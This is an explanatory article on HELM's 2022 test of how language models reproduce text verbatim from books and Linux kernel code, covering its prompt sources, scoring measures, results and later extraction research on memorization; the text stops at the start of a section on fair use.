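# HELM's test of verbatim copying from books and licensed code

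## What does the test ask a model to do?

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is a benchmark that compares language models on the same set of tests. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published it in November 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 30 models from 12 organizations. One of the tests measures verbatim copying. The model receives a prefix, which is the opening of a passage from a book or of a function from the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The testers then compare the model's output with the reference continuation, which is the original text that follows the prefix.

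### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software that runs the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of output takes several hundred such steps. The model has only its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and never reads from a file of the book.

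Training adjusts a language model's next-token probabilities so that the tokens that follow in the training text become more probable. The model mostly learns general regularities of grammar, fact and style, but for some passages it learns to put nearly all its probability on the exact next token, step after step. The chance of reproducing a long passage is the product of the chances at each step, so a small difference per token has a large effect. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it produces a run of 50 correct tokens about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99, it does so about six times in ten. A long exact match is therefore hard to explain by shared style or luck, unless the text is formulaic.

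HELM's test attempts extraction, which means deliberately prompting a model to output text it has memorized. A model has memorized a training text if it encodes the text in a way that would let someone recover a near-exact copy of a substantial part, even if nobody ever asks for it. Regurgitation is the output of memorized text, whether or not the user wanted it. For example, someone who asks for a bedtime story and gets two pages of a published one has received regurgitated text without trying to extract anything.

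HELM prompts a model with the opening of a text to see whether it continues the text verbatim. Successful extraction is good evidence of memorization, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats it that way. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized the text, since a different prompt, or a second try with the same one, might have worked. Usage varies, but Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* uses "verbatim memorization" for the generation of long exact matches, and gives "extractable memorization" and "eidetic memorization" as other names for it. Its example is a 127-page exhibit from the New York Times's lawsuit, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 continued Times articles from their opening sentences.

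### The test's place in HELM

HELM mainly measures how well models do ordinary jobs, using 16 core scenarios that represent uses such as answering questions, summarizing articles and finding documents. For these, Liang and colleagues measured accuracy and, where they could, six other properties, such as fairness and efficiency. Seven targeted evaluations add 26 scenarios, and each isolates one skill or risk: language, knowledge, reasoning, memorization and copyright, disinformation, bias, or toxicity.

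The copying test depends on the model having seen the test material during training. Elsewhere in HELM, such exposure spoils the measurement, and Liang and colleagues devote an appendix to this contamination. A model that never trained on a book has no memorized text from it to reproduce, so a low score is little evidence of how readily the model memorizes what it does see. Liang and colleagues chose content that "likely appears in the pretraining corpus", the large body of text used in a model's first stage of training. They could not confirm this for every model, because some developers had disclosed very little about their training data.

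### Research before HELM

CRFM HELM's documentation, *Scenarios*, traces the method to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They attacked GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, by having it generate a large amount of text, picking out the passages most likely to be copies, and checking whether those passages came from the training data. HELM's version instead starts with a known text, so the tester already has the correct continuation and doesn't need to search for copied passages. But the test can't detect anything a model has memorized outside the chosen texts.

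In a second paper (2022), Carlini and colleagues found that memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage is repeated in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduce duplicated passages more often than passages that occur once.

HELM's design allows some comparison across each of these factors. The models of known size range from 350 million to 530 billion parameters, the prefixes come in several lengths, and one group of books is more likely than the other to be repeated in training data. The choice of books is the only one of these design choices that Liang and colleagues justify by citing the earlier research.

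### The three sources of prompts

The prompts come from random books, bestsellers and the Linux kernel. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, keeps a public copy, *copyright_helm*, for Lighteval, its tool for evaluating models. The file names give the prefix lengths, and SaylorTwift's *Convert dataset to Parquet*, a change to the files' format, lists how many prompts each file holds.

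| Source | Prompts, in the paper's main text | Prompts per file, in the public copy | Prefix lengths | Starting point, in the paper's main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random books | 1,000 | 974 to 984 | 5, 25 or 125 tokens | A randomly chosen paragraph |
| Bestsellers | 20 | 20 | 5, 10, 25, 50, 125 or 250 tokens | The book's first paragraph |
| Linux kernel functions | 2,000 | 1,986 to 1,997 | 1, 5 or 10 lines | The top of the function |

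The random books come from BooksCorpus, which Yukun Zhu and colleagues assembled in 2015 from free online books by authors who were not yet published. The public copy also has a version with three prompts per book, which raises the total to a little over 2,900. Liang and colleagues took the bestsellers from the Guardian's August 2012 list of the best-selling books of all time.

A function is a named block of code that does one job, and its first line normally gives its name and inputs. The Linux kernel is licensed under the GPL, which generally requires anyone who distributes a derivative work to release its source code under the same terms. The code prompts therefore test whether a model copies code that anyone can read but that has conditions on its distribution.

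The test compares random books, which represent average content, with bestsellers, whose text probably appears many times in the training data because people quote famous books, excerpt them and post pirated copies. If repetition drives memorization, models should reproduce more of the bestsellers.

The random-book prompts start somewhere inside a book, while the bestseller prompts start at the opening, which is often the most quoted part. The test therefore can't show whether a higher score for the bestsellers reflects the fame of the book or of its first page. There are also only 20 bestsellers, so one heavily memorized title can move their average.

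### How the prefixes were cut

The file names give the prefix lengths as bare numbers, and the paper's main text gives the unit for books as tokens. The file sizes are consistent with this. The average record is about 1,230 bytes longer in the bestseller file marked 250 than in the one marked 5, or five bytes for each extra unit. A byte holds one letter of plain English text, so the unit must be about the size of a token or a short word. The random-book files grow at almost the same rate. The code files grow by roughly 25 to 33 bytes for each extra line, which is plausible for lines of code. Their names also include a minimum of 20 lines, apparently so that even a ten-line prompt leaves a fair amount of the function to reproduce.

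A longer prefix makes it clearer which text the model should continue. Five tokens from the middle of a novel might fit thousands of books, so a model that continues them differently may have had no way to identify the right one. Failure on the shortest book prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the book. A prefix of 125 tokens, roughly a paragraph, usually fits only one book. The first line of a function can be more informative than its length suggests, because function names are often distinctive.

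The public copy also includes a small separate set of three prompts about one book, Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* Liang and colleagues discuss a parody of this book as a copyright case. One prompt gives the title and the author's name, another adds the first word of the text, and the third simply asks the model to read out the whole book word for word. This third prompt is closer to what an ordinary user might type than anything in the main design.

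### Where the descriptions disagree

Liang and colleagues describe the test in both the main text and an appendix, and the two accounts differ. In the main text, they use 2,000 kernel functions and begin each prompt at the top of a function. In the appendix, they use 1,000 instances and begin the prompts at randomly selected lines. Prompts from the random books start at the beginning of paragraphs in the main text, but at randomly selected sentences in the appendix. They also say in the main text that all 20 bestsellers are in BooksCorpus, but in the appendix they mention only the bestseller list.

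The public copy supports the main text's count of code prompts, since each of its three code files holds almost 2,000. According to the dataset's description, the prompts were "preprocessed and shuffled in HELM", so the figure should reflect HELM's original files. Perhaps Liang and colleagues ran only 1,000 prompts, the number given in the appendix, from a file of 2,000. That would reconcile the counts, but it is a guess.

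The same files suggest that each code prompt begins with the line that names the function, which again favours the main text. The files index each record by its prefix, so two identical prefixes would leave only one entry. Kernel code repeats many lines, such as a lone closing brace or an instruction to return zero, so 2,000 lines picked at random would have included many duplicates. Yet the file of one-line prompts has 1,986 entries. Unless someone filtered out the duplicates and drew replacements, each prompt must begin with a line that is nearly unique to its function, as the line naming it would be.

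File counts cannot show which account is right for the random books, because paragraphs and sentences both begin in varied ways. The CRFM HELM documentation mentions only "a randomly sampled prefix". The difference is probably minor, because every paragraph opens with a sentence and so both accounts describe prompts that start at a natural break inside the book.

According to the documentation, each prefix is paired with "the entire remaining book". This fits the default set, a pilot of nine prompts whose records average about 194,000 bytes, but not the main book files, whose records average only about 10,000 bytes. At five bytes per token, 10,000 bytes is roughly 2,000 tokens, close to the limit of about 2,048 that most of the 30 models could handle at once, including both prompt and output. The shorter reference texts are therefore unlikely to have caused the test to miss much copying.

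The most doubtful point is whether the bestsellers were in BooksCorpus. A collection of free books by unpublished authors is unlikely to include 20 of the best-selling books of all time. The public records contain only a prefix and a stretch of text, so they don't show which corpus a book came from. Liang and colleagues write in a footnote only that they "expect portions of some of the bestsellers to appear repeatedly" in the training data.

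The appendix's wording is safer to rely on. The comparison with random books does not require the bestsellers to be in BooksCorpus, as long as their text appeared somewhere in the models' training data. But the appendix's wording means that nobody had established how often each book appeared in each model's training data, or whether it appeared at all.

### Later use of the test

The Lighteval copy lets other evaluators load the prompts directly, without HELM's own software. CRFM HELM also lists a copyright task from CLEVA, a Chinese-language benchmark, and describes the task's dataset as motivated by HELM's code for the copying test.

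HELM's current documentation still lists the original test, under the name CopyrightScenario. This shows that the code survives, but does not establish that any later HELM leaderboard ran the test on newer models, because the documentation also lists at least one scenario that it marks as archival and impossible to run without private data.

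## How is copying scored, and what did the models of 2022 do?

Most models copied nothing. A few reproduced long stretches of very famous books, and two models built for programming reproduced parts of the Linux kernel. Liang and colleagues used two kinds of measure, one for exact copying and one that tolerates small changes. Both kinds have quirks, and averaging the scores adds another.

### Exact copying

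For exact copying, Liang and colleagues took the "longest common sequence" of the output and the reference continuation, and divided its length by the length of the prefix:

*prefix-normalized score = length of the copied text ÷ length of the prefix*

"Longest common sequence" is not a standard term, and it could mean three things. Suppose the original continues "the old boat rocked gently against the wooden pier all night", and the model writes "softly" in place of "gently". If the match must start at the first word, the model has copied four words. If the match can start anywhere but must be unbroken, it has copied six ("against the wooden pier all night"). If the match can have gaps, it has copied ten.

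HELM's software suggests that the score measures a match starting at the first word. CRFM's *Metrics*, the documentation for the current code, calls the measure "longest common prefix length", where "prefix" means the opening that two texts share, not the prompt. In its example, which uses letters in place of words, the reference is A A D, one output is A A B C, and the score is 2 because both begin with A A. All three readings give 2 for these letters, but the name and the explanation clearly describe a match from the first word. Hugging Face's *Metrics*, the documentation for Lighteval, lists a measure with the same name. Both documents describe later code, so they don't prove what Liang and colleagues ran in 2022, but a match from the first word is by far the most likely reading.

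This measure is strict, so a model that writes a chapter heading the reference lacks and then copies 500 words perfectly scores zero. But a high score is strong evidence of memorization.

CRFM measures the length of a match in words and punctuation marks, not in the model's own tokens. Models split text into tokens differently, so with token counts the same copied sentence would count as longer for one model than for another.

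### Near-exact copying

Edit distance is the smallest number of tokens that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one text into another. Correcting a misplaced chapter heading takes only a few changes, so this measure can detect copies that the exact measure misses.

Edit similarity rescales the distance. Liang and colleagues took it from Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, who define it for two texts *x* and *y* as

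*EditSim(x, y) = 1 − EditDistance(x, y) ÷ max(|x|, |y|)*

where |*x*| is the number of tokens in *x*. Identical texts score 1. In the boat example, one change in 11 words gives 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91.

Lee and colleagues used the formula to find near-duplicate documents in training data. They counted two documents as duplicates only if a faster, rougher check had already paired them and their edit similarity was above 0.8. HELM's description of the copying test gives no such threshold. Without one, a small positive score means little, because unrelated English texts share many common words and some will line up by chance.

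The formula also depends on the lengths of the two texts. If a model copies 200 words perfectly and the scorer compares them with a reference of 2,000 words, the edit distance is 1,800 and the similarity only 0.1. The scorer therefore has to cut the reference to the length of the output before comparing the two. CRFM's documentation doesn't describe this step.

It is also unclear which measure Liang and colleagues divided by the length of the prefix. They mention edit distance and edit similarity together and then add "normalized by length of given prefix". Dividing edit distance this way gives the number of changes per token of prefix, where a lower number means a closer copy. Dividing edit similarity gives strange results, because a perfect copy would score 0.04 after a 25-token prefix and 0.008 after a 125-token prefix. They may have meant the phrase to apply only to edit distance. Until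 that is clear, HELM's edit similarities can't be reliably compared with the threshold of 0.8.

### What an average hides

The prefix-normalized score has no upper limit and depends heavily on the length of the prompt. For example, a hypothetical model that copies 50 tokens from a book would score 50/25, or 2.0, after a 25-token prefix, but 50/125, or 0.4, after a 125-token prefix.

Dividing by the prompt's length makes some sense, because a model that needs only a short prompt to recite a passage has probably memorized it more firmly than one that needs a whole paragraph. But the score combines prompt length with the amount copied, so 250 tokens copied after a 125-token prompt also score 2.0. Averages from prompts of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

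The average score also depends on the number of prompts. In a second constructed example, a model copies 200 tokens after one 25-token prefix and copies nothing else. That output scores 8. The average is 0.008 if the prefix is one of 1,000 random-book prompts and 0.4, or 50 times as high, if it is one of 20 bestseller prompts.

An average of 0.4 over 20 prompts can also come from very different behavior. These constructed cases all use 25-token prefixes:

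| What the model does | Longest copy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies 200 tokens once, and nothing on the other 19 prompts | 200 tokens | 0.4 |
| Copies 50 tokens on each of 4 prompts, and nothing on the other 16 | 50 tokens | 0.4 |
| Matches the first 10 tokens on all 20 prompts | 10 tokens | 0.4 |

A ten-token match may be an ordinary phrase, but a 200-token match is almost certainly a copy. A reader needs the longest match, or the number of outputs whose match reaches some minimum length, to tell the two apart.

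With random books, the lucky guesses that every model makes would make a single real copy hard to see in the average score. Suppose a model has memorized nothing but guesses each next token correctly one time in five. Its average run of correct tokens from the start is 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + ... = 0.25. Dividing by a 25-token prefix gives an average score of 0.01, slightly more than the 0.008 from the single 200-token copy among 1,000 prompts. With 5-token prefixes, the same guesses would average 0.05.

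### What the models copied

Liang and colleagues gave the book prompts to 28 models, all but the two that specialize in code. They gave the kernel prompts only to those two, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and code-cushman-001. Each model produced one output per prompt, because more would have cost too much.

Most models did not copy text verbatim at all, and none reliably reproduced text from the random books. The copying that did occur was long, with some models reproducing large parts of popular books from short prompts. OpenAI's davinci (175 billion parameters) and Anthropic's Anthropic-LM v4-s3 (52 billion) reproduced substantial passages from the first few pages of several Harry Potter books. Anthropic-LM and Meta's OPT (175 billion) reproduced large parts of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

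These descriptions matter more than the averages because they show that some individual copies were long. But Liang and colleagues use phrases such as "large spans" and give no lengths. They show each model's average scores in a chart, and a reader can't work out the length of any one copy from an average.

The Dr. Seuss result probably comes from the separate prompts about that book. The prompt in Hugging Face's *copyright_helm / oh_the_places.json* gives the title and author, so a model that continues it with the real text is recalling the book from its title, not just finishing a given sentence. The prompt is also only about 11 words and punctuation marks long, so a 220-word copy would score 20. If HELM's averages for popular books include this prompt, it could dominate them.

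As expected, models copied more from the bestsellers than from the random books. But this is weaker evidence than 20 separate books would provide, because several of the bestsellers belong to the Harry Potter series, which is unusually famous even for that list. If most of the copying came from those volumes, the test mostly measured copying of Harry Potter rather than of bestsellers in general.

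Liang and colleagues report that the code models reproduced source code from the kernel, sometimes including the comments word for word. Comments are notes to human readers that the computer ignores, so they are better evidence of memorization than the code around them. Two programmers writing the same simple function may well produce the same few lines, since the task leaves little choice, but they are unlikely to explain those lines in identical words.

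### Does copying rise with accuracy?

Liang and colleagues write that the risk of regurgitation "clearly correlates with model accuracy". They report that three highly accurate models copied the most: OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and davinci, and Anthropic-LM.

HELM's accuracy results only partly fit this claim. On the core scenarios, text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model and Anthropic-LM was in the top three. But Liang and colleagues don't name two other accurate models among the heaviest copiers: TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia that ranked second, and Cohere's 52.4-billion-parameter xlarge model, which ranked in the top five. OPT, by contrast, reproduced text from Dr. Seuss, although it is an open model and HELM found that open models were consistently less accurate than the best of the others.

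A correlation across 28 models can hold despite a few exceptions, and TNLG v2 may still have copied more than most. But if most models copied nothing, the correlation depends on the few that did. Liang and colleagues give no correlation coefficient in their discussion. The ranking of the heaviest copiers is also based largely on 20 bestsellers, with one output per prompt, so another round of sampling might have changed the order.

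TNLG v2 also counts against two simpler explanations, one of which is that larger models copy more. Liang and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that "particularly larger models" generated verbatim content, but TNLG v2 was the largest model they tested, and it copied less than Anthropic-LM, which is less than a tenth of its size.

The other explanation, that a model with a better memory for facts also has a better memory for text, does not fit these two models, because Anthropic-LM recited more of the books but knew fewer facts. On NaturalQuestions, a test of general knowledge, TNLG v2 answered 38.5% of the questions correctly without documents to consult, and Anthropic-LM answered 28.7%. On WikiFact, which asks models to complete single facts, TNLG v2 scored 34.3% and Anthropic-LM scored 22.3%.

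Differences in training data are a more plausible explanation. Lee and colleagues trained language models on datasets with and without duplicates. Models trained on the deduplicated data output memorized text ten times less often, and reached the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps. Those models were small, with about 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers measured what they wrote without a prompt. Still, TNLG v2 may have seen fewer copies of the test books than Anthropic-LM did, though HELM has no measurements that could confirm this.

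Within one family of models, the link between accuracy and copying looks much stronger. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and found literal copying rates of 0.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 10.5% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Both come from the same developer and generation, so their training is much more alike than that of two models from rival companies. HELM found that accuracy rose with size within each family but didn't follow size reliably across families. Similarly, a larger and more accurate version of a model probably copies more than a smaller one, but accuracy is a poor guide to which company's model copies most.

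Developers had trained two of the three models that HELM names, text-davinci-002 and Anthropic-LM, to follow instructions. The only other models in HELM with this training were some much smaller OpenAI models. The training evidently didn't stop either of the two from copying, and it can't be the whole cause, since the third model, davinci, copied without it. Chen and colleagues found that alignment training, which adjusts a model's behavior after it has learned from the main body of text, can reduce literal copying. It may also increase the copying of a story's events and characters, which HELM's word-by-word measures would mostly miss.

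### Do code models copy more?

Liang and colleagues also report that code models reproduced source code to a larger degree than the other models reproduced books, on both the exact measure and edit similarity. They limit the claim to "the prompt sources we collected". That limit is important because no model was tested on both books and code, so the higher scores could come from the models, the material, or both.

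There are good reasons to suspect that the code itself raises the scores, since code is more repetitive than prose and kernel functions begin predictably. Under the kernel's style rules, the line after a function's header is normally a single opening brace, so a model that follows this convention can match the first token of many functions without having memorized any of them. Declarations of common variables often follow. The exact measure starts counting at the first token, so these easy matches count toward the score. Edit similarity also rises, because braces, semicolons and return statements line up even between unrelated functions.

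Code models may also have seen a given kernel function far more often in training than text models saw a given paragraph from BooksCorpus. The kernel's license lets anyone copy it, and many people keep complete copies online, whereas random novels by unpublished authors circulate much less. A code model could therefore copy more than a text model even if the two memorize equally well. The bestsellers would be a fairer comparison, but there are only 20 of them.

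The prompts also differ in length, and HELM divides by that length to compute the score. In Hugging Face's copy of the test data, nine extra lines of code take up about 300 bytes, while 120 extra tokens of a random book take up about 650. The longest code prompts are therefore about half as long as the longest random-book prompts, which would roughly double the score for the same amount of copied text. For the shortest prompts, the effect is probably reversed, because a function's header is usually longer than five tokens of prose. We can't tell which effect is larger without knowing how Liang and colleagues combined the prompt lengths.

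The copied comments remain good evidence that the code models had memorized parts of the kernel. But they don't show that code models memorize more than text models, because a text model with the same exposure to the kernel might have reproduced them too.

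## What did the test miss, and what have better measurements found?

Most of the limits of HELM's test made it more likely to miss memorized text than to report copying that hadn't happened. Later researchers have addressed the main limits, mostly by studying open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They found that a few models had memorized far more of a few books than HELM's test could show, but they found very little memorization in most other models and books.

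### One output per prompt

HELM took a single output per prompt, but a model that fails to copy a passage on the first attempt may copy it on the tenth. The extraction probability avoids this problem. It is the probability that a model, given a prefix, generates the reference continuation in one sample. For a continuation of *T* tokens it is a product:

*p = p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_T*

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given the prefix and all the correct tokens so far. Someone who samples *n* times misses every time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one copy is

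*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 0.01, the chance is 1% for one sample and about 63% for 100. Reaching 95% takes about 300 samples.

Taking only one output per prompt matters less when there are many prompts. If a model had an extraction probability of 0.01 on each of 1,000 random books, one output per book would still have produced about ten copies on average. With the same probability on each of 20 bestsellers, the model would have copied nothing in about four out of five runs of the test. Chance therefore mattered most for the 20 bestsellers, which gave HELM its most interesting results.

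Hayes and colleagues, who proposed the measure, find *p* by running the model once over the real text and multiplying the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens, so they don't need to draw hundreds of samples. This requires access to those probabilities, which is one reason the best measurements come from open-weight models.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, A. Feder Cooper, Mark Lemley and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it is at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87% (as a geometric mean). To check for false alarms, they tested Llama 3.1 models on books published after the models were trained. In one, a 2025 novel, the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the threshold. Every other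 passage was more than a trillion times too improbable to pass. Passing the threshold is therefore good evidence of memorization. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary user would see, because a passage at 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 attempts, and only after a prompt taken from the book.

### An average over many books

Averages like HELM's can hide a single heavily memorized book, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured each book separately. Their paper has several versions, which cover different books and models. All the figures here come from the latest version, which covers 200 books and 14 models.

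The books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. From each book, the researchers took a stretch of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prefix, and computed the extraction probability of the other 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping stretches. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one 50-token continuation whose extraction probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

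Most models had not memorized most books, in whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, which had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. The same model passed the 0.1% threshold on only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. The table compares coverage of the Harry Potter book and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

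| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or higher | At 10% or higher | At 50% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

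At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the Harry Potter book rises to about 96.3%. All three models trained on Books3, so how much of a book a model memorizes doesn't depend only on whether the book was in its training data. Coverage also differs widely between developers. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49.1%, against 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models of similar size. The researchers couldn't confirm what those two had trained on.

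A model with high coverage can reproduce a book in pieces, each after a prompt from the real text, but it can't necessarily recite the book from start to finish. Llama 3.1 70B did so for Harry Potter. Starting from the first few words of the first chapter, it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with the researchers supplying a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The copy scored 0.992 on a measure of word-by-word similarity where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues call this an extreme case.

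The 200 books don't give a reliable estimate for books in general, because the researchers drew only half of them at random. They chose the other 100, including popular titles they suspected models would know well. The tested models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't describe models sold in late 2026 either.

Prompt length also made a large difference in the study. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. None of HELM's book prefixes came close to 800 tokens, so some of its failures to extract text may have come from prompts that were too short. Still, long sections of some books stayed below the extraction threshold at every prefix length, including 800 tokens.

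### Small changes and retold stories

HELM's edit similarity could detect a slightly altered copy, but only if the copy appeared in the single output that HELM collected. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) extended the extraction probability to slightly altered copies. They estimated the total probability of all continuations that differ from the original 50 tokens by at most five edits.

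Computing that total exactly is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two of the 50. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% requires about 100,000 samples. The researchers instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, extend them, and discard the rest. They then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The sum can miss some near copies but never overstates the total, and it takes about as much compute as 20 samples.

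Cooper, Lemley and colleagues illustrate the method on a web page, *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, with the line in *The Great Gatsby* that calls Tom and Daisy "careless people". The most probable continuation from Llama 1 13B ends in an ellipsis where the book has a period. It has a probability of 14.8%, compared with 14.3% for the exact text. A test that took only the most probable continuation and required an exact match would not detect the copying. The near copies that the search found have a combined probability of at least 71.6%, five times that of the exact text.

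Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on a sample of 10,000 passages from Wikipedia that were in its training data. The share they could extract depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most probable continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The loosest matching gives a count about four times that of the strictest. The count for Wikipedia text that OLMo 2 could not have seen stayed near zero at every level of strictness, so the extra matches weren't simply chance resemblances.

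Counting near-exact copies as well as exact ones added 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* to those that Llama 2 70B reproduced often enough to qualify. For about 80% of the added passages, the probability of the exact text was zero, because the study's sampling rule allows only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and one excluded token rules out the whole passage. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. The smallest Llama 2 model gained only 76 passages, so exact matching underestimates copying most for the larger models.

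Edit distance still can't detect a story retold in new words. CopyBench, the 2024 benchmark discussed earlier, measured copying of plot and characters as well as wording. Chen and colleagues gave models the beginning of a story based on an event from a well-known novel and asked for an original continuation. They counted plot copying if the continuation contained more than five events from a list based on the novel's summary, and character copying if it named more than three of the novel's characters that the prompt had not mentioned. Plot copying rose from 2.3% of stories with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 6.9% with the 70-billion-parameter version, and character copying rose from 4.5% to 15.6%.

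These measures can rise when literal copying falls. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo copied text less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.4% against 2.0%) but copied plots more often (3.4% against 1.5%). A filter that blocks word-for-word copying cut Llama 3 70B's literal rate from 10.5% to 0.6% but left its plot copying about the same. The plot scores are rougher than the others because they rely on another model to detect each event, and its results agreed only moderately well with human readers' judgments. The prompts also begin partway through a known story, which encourages some overlap.

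### Unknown training data

HELM's testers didn't know how often each book appeared in each model's training data, so they couldn't separate the effect of repetition from other causes. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, solved this by training their own models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted chosen texts into the training data up to 256 times, picking the number for each text at random. They also removed documents that already contained the texts, to keep the counts accurate.

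Memorization increased with the number of copies, and the larger model needed fewer of them. The same number of copies led to less memorization when the training data totaled 500 billion tokens than when it totaled 100 billion. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, 1-billion-parameter models had forgotten them by the end. The models memorized more when the copies were all in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training. The order of the training data could therefore change a model's score on HELM's test even if the books in the data stayed the same.

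In Hubble, Wei and colleagues controlled how many copies of each passage they inserted into the training data from popular and unpopular books in Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books. They expected the models to memorize the popular books better, but the smaller model showed no noticeable difference and the larger one, with 8 billion parameters, showed only a slight one. This supports the view that HELM's bestsellers scored higher because their text appeared more often in the training data, and not because people discuss those books more. But an 8-billion-parameter model is small, and discussions of a book might help a larger model memorize it more.

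Hubble also shows how much memorization an exact-match test can miss. When the training data contained four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted the passage measurably better than text outside its training data. Its ability to reproduce such passages exactly began to rise only at 16 copies.

A passage's position in the training data also affects whether a model copies it. Developers feed text to a model in blocks that fill its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of which came from Gutenberg books. The researchers repeated some of the 8,192-token blocks up to 128 times, then prompted the models with text from different places within those blocks.

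Prompts from the very start of a block worked best. Given just the first 50 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of the 500 passages it had seen 128 times. Recall fell sharply when the prompt came from even slightly later in the block, and longer prompts only partly made up for this.

In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated block with unrelated text, so that the repeated part always began deep inside the window. The largest model's overlap score after 128 repetitions fell from 0.965 to 0.181, on a measure where unrelated texts score about 0.18 and identical ones score 1. The model had clearly still learned from the repeated text, even though the prompts failed to extract it. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens in its predictions at each step, was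 3.6 on passages it had seen 128 times and 82 on those it had seen once.

Some of the gap HELM found between bestsellers and random books could reflect the prompts' position in training documents. Only the bestseller prompts came from the first page, which would often begin a training document. Position is unlikely to matter much for the most heavily memorized books, since Llama 3.1 70B could continue *Harry Potter* from almost anywhere.

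Researchers can also use controlled insertions to test a remedy. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, which also supported Xu's study. Its developers changed the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, so that it ignores about 2% of tokens. The model never gets corrected on those tokens, so it has to guess them from general knowledge of the language. If a 500-token passage contained ten of them and the model guessed each correctly half the time, it would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. Test models trained this way recalled little text verbatim, and the developers report no measurable memorization of the books they inserted into Apertus's own training data.

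That result is promising because the method reduces memorization during training and doesn't depend on a filter afterwards. But exact matching would exaggerate the benefit. Any reader would still consider a passage with one wrong token in every 50 a copy, so a fair test of the method has to count near-verbatim text.

### Chat models

HELM tested few models trained to follow instructions and no consumer chat products. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month HELM appeared. Most later studies have the same gap because they use base models, which continue the text they are given. A chat model may answer the same prompt with a summary, a question or a refusal, which would score zero even if the model had memorized the passage.

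Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Literal copying fell from 10.5% to 0.2% in Llama 3 70B after this training. In Mistral's Mixtral, it fell from 1.0% to 0.1%, but plot copying rose from 1.3% to 2.0%. The researchers couldn't tell how the training had reduced literal copying, because the companies had not published the data they used for it. The memorized text may have become harder to recover, or the models may have learned to respond differently to that kind of prompt.

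Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues have since extracted book text from production models, the versions companies offer to customers (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

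## What can such measurements show about copyright?

HELM's scores measure how much text a model copied, and Liang and colleagues caution that they do not by themselves quantify legal risk. Extracting a book from a model doesn't settle whether the model's developer has infringed the book's copyright, because a court also considers why someone copied a work, what kind of work it was, and whether the copy competes with the original.

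### Fair use

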